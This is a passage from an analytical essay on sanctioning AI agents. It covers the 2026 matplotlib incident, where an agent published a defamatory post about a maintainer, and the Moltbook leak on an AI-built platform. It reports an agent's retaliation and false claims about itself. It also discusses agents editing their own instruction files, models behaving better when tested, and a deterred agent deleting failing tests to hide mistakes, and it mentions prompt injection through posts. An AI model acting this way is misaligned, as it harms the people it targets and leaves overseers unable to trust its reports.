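| Change its instructions | Operator | If the agent follows them | Nobody | Often |
| Retrain the model | Model developer | Yes, wherever people use the new version | The developer, because of the cost | Usually, though it may cause new faults |
| Withdraw the model | Model developer | Yes, if the replacement is better | The developer, strongly | No, it puts another model in its place |

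Narrowing permissions is probably the most useful of these for an ordinary fault. If the ticket site's agent can't change who can open a folder, it can't expose the receipts again, even if it has no record of the first leak. The drawback is that a person now has to make those changes.

The column on deterrence lists only people, because an agent with nothing to lose has no reason to fear a ban. An agent may run the tests more reliably after a warning that it will otherwise lose access, but this may be only because the warning mentions the tests. An operator could check by giving the warning in half of the agent's sessions and a plain request to run the tests in the other half. If the agent runs the tests equally reliably in both, the threat made no difference.

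The table leaves out moral communication and retribution because the six measures hardly differ on them. A project can attach a public statement of disapproval to any of the measures, and people will understand it even if the agent doesn't. None of the measures achieves retribution unless the agent deserves to suffer, and today's agents probably don't.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The matplotlib incident of February 2026 shows how these measures work on an agent whose operator is hiding. Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, described the incident in four posts, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The volunteers were already struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code, and they required a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood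 it.

Shambaugh had found a way to make part of the library slightly faster. He wrote it up as a "good first issue", a task set aside for beginners. He says this took longer than making the change himself would have, but it would give a newcomer some practice. An account called crabby-rathbun then submitted the change. It went by the name MJ Rathbun, and its website described it as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request and explained that the issue was for human contributors.

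On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, and it claimed that he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also linked the post on the closed request, with a comment that Willison quotes: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

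Shambaugh had set this task aside to teach somebody, and an experienced programmer who took it would have defeated that purpose just as the agent did. The teaching purpose can therefore justify the refusal. The charge of prejudice would have some merit if the project had refused useful code only because of who wrote it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to accept from anyone, but that can't justify the original refusal because they decided it afterward.

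Shambaugh replied on the closed request that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban. He held off because nobody had faced this situation before, and he said that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for it. The agent posted an apology and kept sending changes to other projects.

The attack seems to have persuaded some people. Shambaugh informally estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked to its post instead of his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and quoted Shambaugh saying things that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article, and the reporter apologised.

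### What the operator claimed

Everything the agent did in public left a record that anyone could read. Its dealings with its operator are much less certain, because the only source for them is the operator, who has remained anonymous.

The operator's account appears in Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. The operator told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about the work, and usually answered its reports in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind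 the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's standing instructions. In it, the agent is a "scientific programming God" whose instructions are to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not stand down and not be an asshole. The agent posted a version that matches except for some missing lines at the end. But OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, so even if it is genuine, we don't know who wrote which line. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" was added.

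Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an agent. The activity records fit his low figure for an impostor. According to The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. But we can't tell from these records what the operator told the agent before or during those hours. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but pointed out that prompting one to do it would also be trivial.

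The most damaging part of the operator's account is the admission that the agent told them about the angry reaction to its post. The agent ran for six days after publishing the post, and the operator gave no reason for leaving it running. People seldom invent facts that make them look worse, so this admission is easier to believe than the denials. We can also criticise the operator without settling who thought of the attack, because an operator who knew about the post could have taken it down that day.

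### Who faced consequences

A human contributor who did the same would have broken several of the seven rules. After the refusal, she could have asked for an explanation, as Shambaugh said in his reply, but she would have had to accept the decision. After the attack, she would have owed the project an explanation and Shambaugh a correction of anything false. She would also have expected a ban. If she had used her real name, the post might have come up at her next job interview.

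The agent lost one pull request. It apologised, which was no penalty, and the post stayed up. Its GitHub account went quiet around the time that Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, so deleting it, the usual sanction, would have been a mistake. The operator lost an experiment and faced some anger from strangers, but stayed anonymous, which made a lawsuit or a ban difficult. No model developer faced any consequences, because it isn't publicly known whose model wrote the post.

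The Ars Technica reporter probably suffered more for the invented quotations than the operator did for the attack. Shambaugh considers the retraction an example of accountability working. Readers knew who to be angry with, and the site needed to repair its reputation.

Matplotlib's maintainers can now penalize people for what their agents do. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, as of mid-2026, forbids bots and agents to open issues, submit changes or post comments. The maintainers may ban users who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub. The developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, voted in late February on whether to copy matplotlib's policy. Jehudi (2026) suggested a milder wording that would let the NuttX developers ban people for low-value automated work but leave room for useful agents. Either version could deter somebody who values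 her own GitHub account, but would do little to deter an operator like Rathbun's, who had given the agent separate accounts.

### What a ban leaves in place

Banning a person works because she has one memory and one reputation, and she keeps both after she leaves. An AI contributor doesn't have either in the same way. Shambaugh calls the agent that attacked him ephemeral, editable and endlessly duplicable, and each of these properties undermines a different sanction.

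An agent's sessions are short, and a reprimand may not carry over from one to the next. According to Rathbun's SOUL.md, it would "wake up fresh" each session, and its files were its memory. An apology in one session therefore has no effect on the next unless a person or the agent saves the lesson in a file that the agent reads in later sessions. Even then, the agent may later edit the file.

Accounts are easy to replace. If creating a new one takes ten minutes, a ban delays the operator by ten minutes. A project could make bans more effective by accepting agents only from operators who have proved who they are, since a banned operator would have to find someone willing to let her use their identity.

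Models are the hardest to sanction fairly, because thousands of agents may run on the same one. If a project banned a model for what one agent did, it would exclude many operators whose agents had never attacked anyone. With Rathbun, it isn't clear which model to ban, because its operator kept switching models.

In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent argued that operators have no real way to discipline it. It wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, since the operator could also have taken away the agent's blog, replaced its model or switched it off. The comment is unreliable anyway, because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself.

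A sanction has to address whatever caused the behaviour and could cause it again. If the cause was a line in SOUL.md, the agent's instruction file, somebody has to remove the line and prevent the agent from restoring it. If the model tends to retaliate regardless of its instructions, the developer has to retrain it. If the operator wanted the attack, the sanction has to apply to the operator, because editing the file won't help.

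An operator can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time. Rathbun's operator could have run the same SOUL.md with several models, then run each model with OpenClaw's standard version of the file. If the agent attacked people only when its instructions included "Don't stand down", that line would be the likely cause. Shambaugh asked for the file's history because it might have shown whether a person or the agent had made the file so combative.

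Outsiders usually can't run these experiments, but they can still narrow an agent's permissions, which works even if they don't know why it misbehaved. If an agent needs a person's approval to publish anything, it can't publish an attack on its own, whether the idea came from the model, the file or the operator. If the operator approves an attack, the approval shows who is responsible, and the project can ban them.

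### Checking that the behaviour has changed

Shambaugh notes that Rathbun attacked nobody else. The instruction to act more professionally may have worked, but if attacks were always rare, the agent might have gone those last few days without another one anyway.

A project may have to wait a long time to learn whether a correction worked. Suppose the ticket site's agent leaves a folder open in 5% of its changes. The operator corrects its instructions, and the next 20 changes are fine. If the correction had no effect, the chance of 20 good changes in a row would still be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 good changes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The number needed is roughly three divided by the original failure rate, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand changes would take about 3,000.

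An operator can check for a rare fault more quickly by recreating the situation that led to it. The operator could make a private copy of a project, have invented maintainers refuse the agent's changes, sometimes rudely, and give the agent a blog that nobody else can see. The version of the agent from before the correction should take the same test. If the old version doesn't attack anyone either, the test isn't provoking enough to show that the new one has improved.

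The test situations need to vary too, because an agent that has learned not to blog about maintainers might email their employers instead. The operator should also check that the agent can still disagree, since one that gives in to every reviewer will give in to the mistaken ones. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, so somebody still has to watch its real work after it passes. A new model or an edited file is a reason to test again.

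A volunteer project can't do all this for every stranger's agent, but it can leave the work to the operator. Maintainers could block the agent until its operator explains the cause, describes the correction and shows them the test results. This gives the operator a reason to fix the agent, whereas a permanent ban would mostly encourage her to open another account.

### Wanting to punish an agent anyway

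If all this worked, Rathbun would be harmless and its operator would have learned to supervise it, but some people would still feel that somebody should suffer for the attack. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher coined the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want a wrongdoer punished but can find nobody who deserves it. A retribution gap depends on what people want, unlike a responsibility gap, which depends on whether anybody is actually responsible.

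In an essay for The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley summarises Danaher's argument about robots and punishment. Danaher argues that people are retributive by nature but won't want to punish robots, because robots don't seem to deserve it, so their desire for retribution will go unsatisfied. He fears that people will then pick a scapegoat, such as a programmer who did nothing wrong. Frequent harm by robots might also weaken support for retribution in general, which Cogley thinks might not be bad.

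People appear to want to punish robots, contrary to the prediction that they wouldn't. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't credit them with mental states, but they doubted that the punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents have assets or physical independence, without which an agent can't be fined or deprived of its freedom.

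So Danaher may be right that people will be dissatisfied, though for a different reason. They do want to punish the machine, but don't expect doing so to give them what they want from punishment. One explanation is that they mainly want somebody to declare the act wrong. Another is that anybody who has just read about an injury will agree that something should be done to whatever caused it.

These surveys were done before coding agents became common, and real victims may want something else. Shambaugh asked the operator to switch the agent off, but he wanted lawmakers to provide a way to trace agents to their owners and make the owners liable. He is only one victim, and an unusually well-informed one. A 2025 paper called for research into what punishment the public expects in such cases. It would be particularly useful to know whether people would be satisfied with a full explanation and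 a penalty for the operator, or would still want the agent deleted.

### Cogley's case for punishing robots

Cogley thinks that punishing a robot could make sense, though he has future military robots in mind and not today's software. In his main example, which he takes from Robert Sparrow, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley adds that it knew of a recent case in which a surrender had been a trap. His argument goes roughly as follows:

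1. A robot that works among people will make moral mistakes, so its designers should build it to respond to blame.
2. It can do this through what Cogley calls machine guilt, a state that records that an act was wrong and how seriously, and changes how the robot will act in future. The state needn't feel like anything.
3. A robot with machine guilt can do wrong, acknowledge it and change. It therefore deserves blame for what it does within its own line of work.
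4. We punish people to deter others, restore trust, express condemnation and teach. Punishing such a robot could do all of these.
5. So if these are good reasons to punish people, they are also good reasons to punish the robot.

One objection is that punishment has to hurt, and this robot feels no pain. Cogley concedes that "punishment" is then the wrong word, and writes "punishment*" for destroying or disabling a robot in a way that condemns what it did. He then argues that the lack of pain is an advantage. We hurt people partly because the pain of guilt helps them improve, so if a robot can improve without pain, punishing* it needs less justification. He considers any remaining wish to see it suffer sadistic, and thinks we shouldn't try to satisfy it.

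This is a good answer to the objection about pain. The argument's fourth step is weaker, because there are simpler ways to achieve each of the four aims. Destroying a robot teaches it nothing. Disabling it for a month teaches it only if its designers built it to learn from being disabled, and they could have built it to learn from being told. Cogley accepts this and says designers could make robots that don't need punishment*, as long as the robots would deserve it. But then the reasons to punish* them become very weak.

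Deterrence could even do harm. A robot that feels nothing could be deterred only if avoiding punishment were one of its goals, and hiding its mistakes would serve that goal just as well as not making them. A coding agent with that goal might learn to delete a failing test instead of reporting it, and its reports are some of the best evidence maintainers have.

Restoring trust and expressing condemnation are better reasons to sanction a robot, because they don't depend on what it learns. People might trust an army more after it publicly scrapped the aircraft that bombed the soldiers, but whether they should depends on whether the other aircraft have the same fault. Cogley also suggests, in reply to Danaher, that robots that merely seem to be moral agents would be enough to satisfy people's desire for retribution. A company could exploit this by publicly deleting one agent while thousands of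 others ran on the same model. People who held the robot Robovie accountable for a false score would have been satisfied with punishing the wrong party, because a hidden experimenter was controlling it.

Cogley also argues that if we find no good reason to punish* such robots, we should doubt our reasons for punishing people. This has some force against anyone who defends prison only as a way to teach or deter. But a practice can be justified for people and pointless for robots if robots can be changed in easier ways. For example, engineers may be able to find and delete the instruction that made a robot bomb prisoners, then rerun the same situation to check whether it accepts their surrender, which nobody can do with a person.

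## The Moltbook data exposure under three sets of rules

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was an outsider to matplotlib, and the maintainers could refuse its change. An AI assistant apparently wrote the whole Moltbook platform, and within days of the launch strangers could read users' private data.

Moltbook is a forum like Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it and had only supplied a vision of the architecture, Cyber Daily reported. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, he used an OpenClaw-based assistant he had named Clawd Clawderberg. The assistant then ran much of the site. Schlicht told NBC News that it welcomed new users, made announcements and deleted spam, and that he did none of this himself,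 according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*.

We have only Schlicht's word for how little he did. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, as saying the site had "zero human touch", a stronger version of the same claim. But Nagli examined the site from outside and couldn't see who had typed what.

### A public key with no rules behind it

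Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. When you open a site like this, your browser downloads code containing a key for requesting data from the database. Anyone who looks at the code can copy the key. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that this is normal, because the key only identifies the project. Protection depends on row-level security, which is a set of database rules that set which records each visitor may read or change. For example, a rule might let an owner see her own email address but nobody else's.

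Anyone with a public key could reach Moltbook's Supabase database over the web. That is safe as long as the data behind the key has its own access controls, but Moltbook's had none. Supabase makes its databases reachable over the web by default, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026).

Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes and could use it to read about 1.5 million authentication tokens, the passwords that agents use to prove their identity. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The researchers could also read about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

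They could also change content on the site, and they edited a post to prove it. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that this was dangerous because many of the agents reading the site had access to their owners' files and passwords. An attacker could have hidden instructions for them in an ordinary post.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. Wiz reported it to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29 the Moltbook team had protected the tables of agents and owners, but the private messages stayed open until 00:13 the next day. Wiz then noticed that strangers could still edit posts and, after the team fixed that, found another table with 29,631 email addresses. The team finished at 01:00. Wiz traces the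 problem to a single setting, but the repair took four rounds, with Wiz pointing out what the team had missed.

Reports disagree about how many email addresses were exposed. Wiz's total is 35,000, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, and Carrier Management (2026) mentions the addresses of more than 6,000 owners. Wiz's breakdown doesn't obviously match its total, because it lists more than 17,000 owners as well as 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. The numbers would fit if only about 6,000 of the owners had an address on file, since 6,000 and 29,631 make roughly 35,600. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Wiz's search, which skipped owners with no address.

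The count of 1.5 million tokens also overstates how many people the leak affected. Nagli told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes.

### What happened to Moltbook afterwards

It isn't clear when, or whether, Moltbook replaced the tokens after the leak. TechRadar reports that the site briefly went offline and reset them all. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* reports that O'Reilly assumed the site hadn't reset them, but he was guessing because Schlicht had stopped answering him. Both could be right if the reset came after O'Reilly spoke to Gizmodo.

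Meta bought Moltbook in March and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, Fortune (2026) reported. Days later the site replaced five short rules with full terms of service. The new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios de las acciones* adds that this applies regardless of the user's supervision, knowledge or intent. The earlier terms had made the agents themselves responsible for posts, according to Digital Today.

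The site is still running. On 1 October 2026 it claimed 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified human owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September. The agents' posts have become more practical, and the share about security and permissions has doubled to 13.8%.

### Who would have done what

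The table shows how three sets of rules would have divided the work after the leak. "The assistant" refers to Clawderberg, assuming it built the site as Schlicht described.

| Task | AI bound exactly like a human builder | AI exempt, only people accountable | Rules divided between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | The assistant | Schlicht | Schlicht |
| Replace the tokens | The assistant | Schlicht, by any means he likes | Schlicht decides how, the assistant does it, and he checks the result |
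| Explain the fault | The assistant | Schlicht | The assistant supplies its records, and Schlicht justifies the launch |
| Pay for losses | The assistant, which has no money | Schlicht or his company | Schlicht or his company |
| Improve the AI's later work | Ban the assistant, or require it to run better tests | Up to Schlicht | The assistant must pass an access test before each release, and Schlicht signs for the result |
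| Left undone | Payment, and any check on the assistant | Any standard for the AI's work | Any independent check on Schlicht |

### The assistant bound like an engineer

Suppose Schlicht had hired an engineer who built the site by herself and left the database open. He would have expected her to help warn users, replace the tokens and explain her mistake, and he might have dismissed her. The assistant could have attempted most of those tasks. It already made the site's announcements, so it could have posted a warning within minutes.

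Users would have had little reason to trust the warning, though, because anyone could edit the site's content until 00:44. An email would have been safer, but Moltbook may have had addresses for only a minority of owners.

Replacing the tokens is harder. A program can generate new ones in seconds, but O'Reilly pointed out to Gizmodo that replacing them would lock every agent out. Schlicht could send out the new ones only if he had recorded a way to reach each agent's owner. Just over 16,000 agents had verified accounts. For the rest, it was probably safest to cancel the tokens and let the owners register again, which might have cut the number of agents the site advertised by about 99% in the week it became famous. An employer wouldn't leave that decision to an engineer, and Schlicht probably wouldn't have left it to his assistant.

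The assistant couldn't have paid anyone, and banning it would have achieved little, since a new assistant running on the same model might well have left out the same rules.

A defender of full binding could reply that an engineer's employer also answers for her work, so treating the AI exactly like a human builder would still leave Schlicht responsible. That is true, and users would get their warning and perhaps some compensation. But Schlicht would be doing everything that requires authority or money, while the assistant would contribute only technical work, which he could have told it to do anyway.

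Moltbook's earlier terms bound the AI but not its owner. If an agent on the site had published an attack like the one on Shambaugh, those terms would have directed the victim to the agent.

### Schlicht alone accountable

If only people are accountable, users at least know to contact Schlicht. He has to warn them, deal with the exposed tokens, and pay for any losses. Moltbook now applies much the same rule to its users, though its terms, as the press describes them, cover agents that use the site and not the assistant that built it. If Schlicht were held to that standard, he couldn't excuse the leak by saying that he hadn't written the code.

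However, he might have trouble explaining the fault. He could say why he launched the site without having anyone check it, but may not know how the database came to be open. If the assistant had no duty to keep notes, perhaps nobody can find out.

These rules also leave the quality of the AI's work entirely to Schlicht. When O'Reilly told him about the fault, he said he would have AI try to fix it, according to Gizmodo. The rules allow this if he answers for the result, but somebody who doesn't know what to look for can't tell whether a fix is complete. We don't know whether the assistant wrote the four fixes, but whoever did needed Wiz to find the remaining holes.

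A company with lawyers and insurers would probably insist on tests anyway, because it would have to pay for leaks. But according to Mediafax, Schlicht said he made Moltbook in his spare time out of curiosity, and someone in that position may not think about liability until an outsider tells him the database is exposed.

### The rules divided between them

Under the divided rules, the assistant's work has to meet the standard we would expect of a competent engineer, who would check before launch that strangers can't read private records. A simple way to check is to use the public key to request somebody else's email address and see whether the database returns it. Wiz did roughly this, and the assistant could have done it too.

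Schlicht would then have signed for the result. He could have done so honestly without understanding the code, because anyone can see whether the test returns a list of email addresses. Full binding would also require the test, but nobody who would face consequences for skipping it would have to check whether the assistant ran it.

The test would also improve later work more reliably than a reprimand. It stays with the project, so code from a new session or a different model has to pass it too. To catch everything Wiz found, it would have needed to cover both read and write access to every table.

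A person might have made the same mistake. Nagli says Wiz has found it on many other sites built this way, but Wiz didn't compare them with similar sites that people wrote by hand, so the evidence doesn't show that AI did worse than a human beginner would have. That comparison doesn't matter under this rule, since both would have to pass the same test.

The weakness of the divided rules is that Schlicht would be signing for his own benefit. In the Linux kernel, a contributor signs and a maintainer can reject her code. On Moltbook, the founder was the operator, the reviewer and an owner of the business. Wiz and O'Reilly reviewed the site for free after it had opened. Wiz sells security services and gains publicity from such discoveries, but a less famous site can't count on a free review.

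Wiz suggests that AI assistants turn on the access rules by default when they set up a Supabase database, and that the services that put sites online scan them for this kind of fault. This would protect users even when a site's founder doesn't think to ask for these safeguards. It would also help other sites with the same fault, which no rule inside Moltbook could do.

### Facts that would change the verdict

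Based on what is publicly known, the divided rules are the best of the three, mainly because they give a person a reason to make sure the test was run, but several important facts are missing.

Schlicht's instructions matter most. If he asked the assistant to keep users' data private and it falsely reported that it had, he would deserve less blame, the model's developer might owe part of the cost, and the case for testing the assistant's claims would be even stronger. If he never mentioned privacy, the standard would have supplied the missing requirement. If he told the assistant to leave the access rules off because they were slowing him down, the decision was his, and holding people accountable would be nearly enough, though we might still want an assistant that objected.

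It is also unknown whether the assistant warned him. A founder who launches after a clear warning knew about the risk and should bear most of the blame. If the assistant gave no warning, it matters whether it could have spotted the problem. Somebody could test this by giving the same model a copy of the database's layout and asking what a stranger could read. Wiz remarks that AI tools don't yet account for access controls on a developer's behalf, which makes it more likely that the assistant gave no warning, but this remark is about AI tools in general.

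To run that test, we would need to know which model the assistant used. The assistant's name comes from Clawdbot, OpenClaw's original name and a tribute to Claude, but OpenClaw agents can run on models from several companies. If the model left the rules off in half the databases it set up, its developer could have discovered this and should share the cost. If it left them off in one database in a thousand, preventing the leak was mainly Schlicht's job.

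We also don't know whether anyone copied the data before the fix. Wiz showed what a thief could have done and says it deleted the data it had accessed. Since O'Reilly found the same hole separately, others may have found it too. If there were no other large downloads in the database's logs, issuing new tokens and warning users would repair most of the damage. If there were, people whose OpenAI keys were in the messages may have paid for somebody else's use. A prompt warning would have let them cancel those keys in a minute, and might have saved them more money than compensation would later have repaid.

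Wiz's timeline gives times to the minute, but it doesn't include a notice to users. If Schlicht warned them and replaced the tokens within a day or so, making him alone accountable would have worked well enough after the leak, and the divided rules would have been better only at preventing it. If he did neither, making him alone accountable wouldn't have been enough, and users would have needed somebody with the power to make him act. Meta might now have that power, or might owe the users money itself, but the companies didn't disclose the financial terms of the sale.

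### Records that would answer these questions

A platform that AI builds would need to keep:

- every instruction to the assistant, with the time, the person who gave it, and the model and version that received it
- the assistant's warnings and progress reports, with the person's replies
- a list of the decisions that affect users, such as who can read each table, and who settled each one
- the result of each access test, including what the tester asked for and what came back
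- the name of whoever approved the launch, and what that person looked at first
- the database's own log of which tables each visitor read or changed, and how much they took
- after a fault, the time of each fix and who or what wrote it, and when users received a warning and new tokens
- a way to contact each agent's owner that doesn't depend on the agent's token.

The first two would show what Schlicht asked for and whether the assistant objected, and would let someone else repeat the request with the same model. The database log would show whether anyone besides Wiz and O'Reilly had accessed the database.

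The records should be stored where neither the assistant nor a visitor with the public key can alter them. They also need to be kept private, because people paste passwords into instructions, just as Moltbook's agents put OpenAI keys into private messages. Software can save most of this information automatically, so even a one-person site could keep it. Storing a contact address for every owner lets a site send out new tokens after a leak, but it also means that a leak could expose more addresses.
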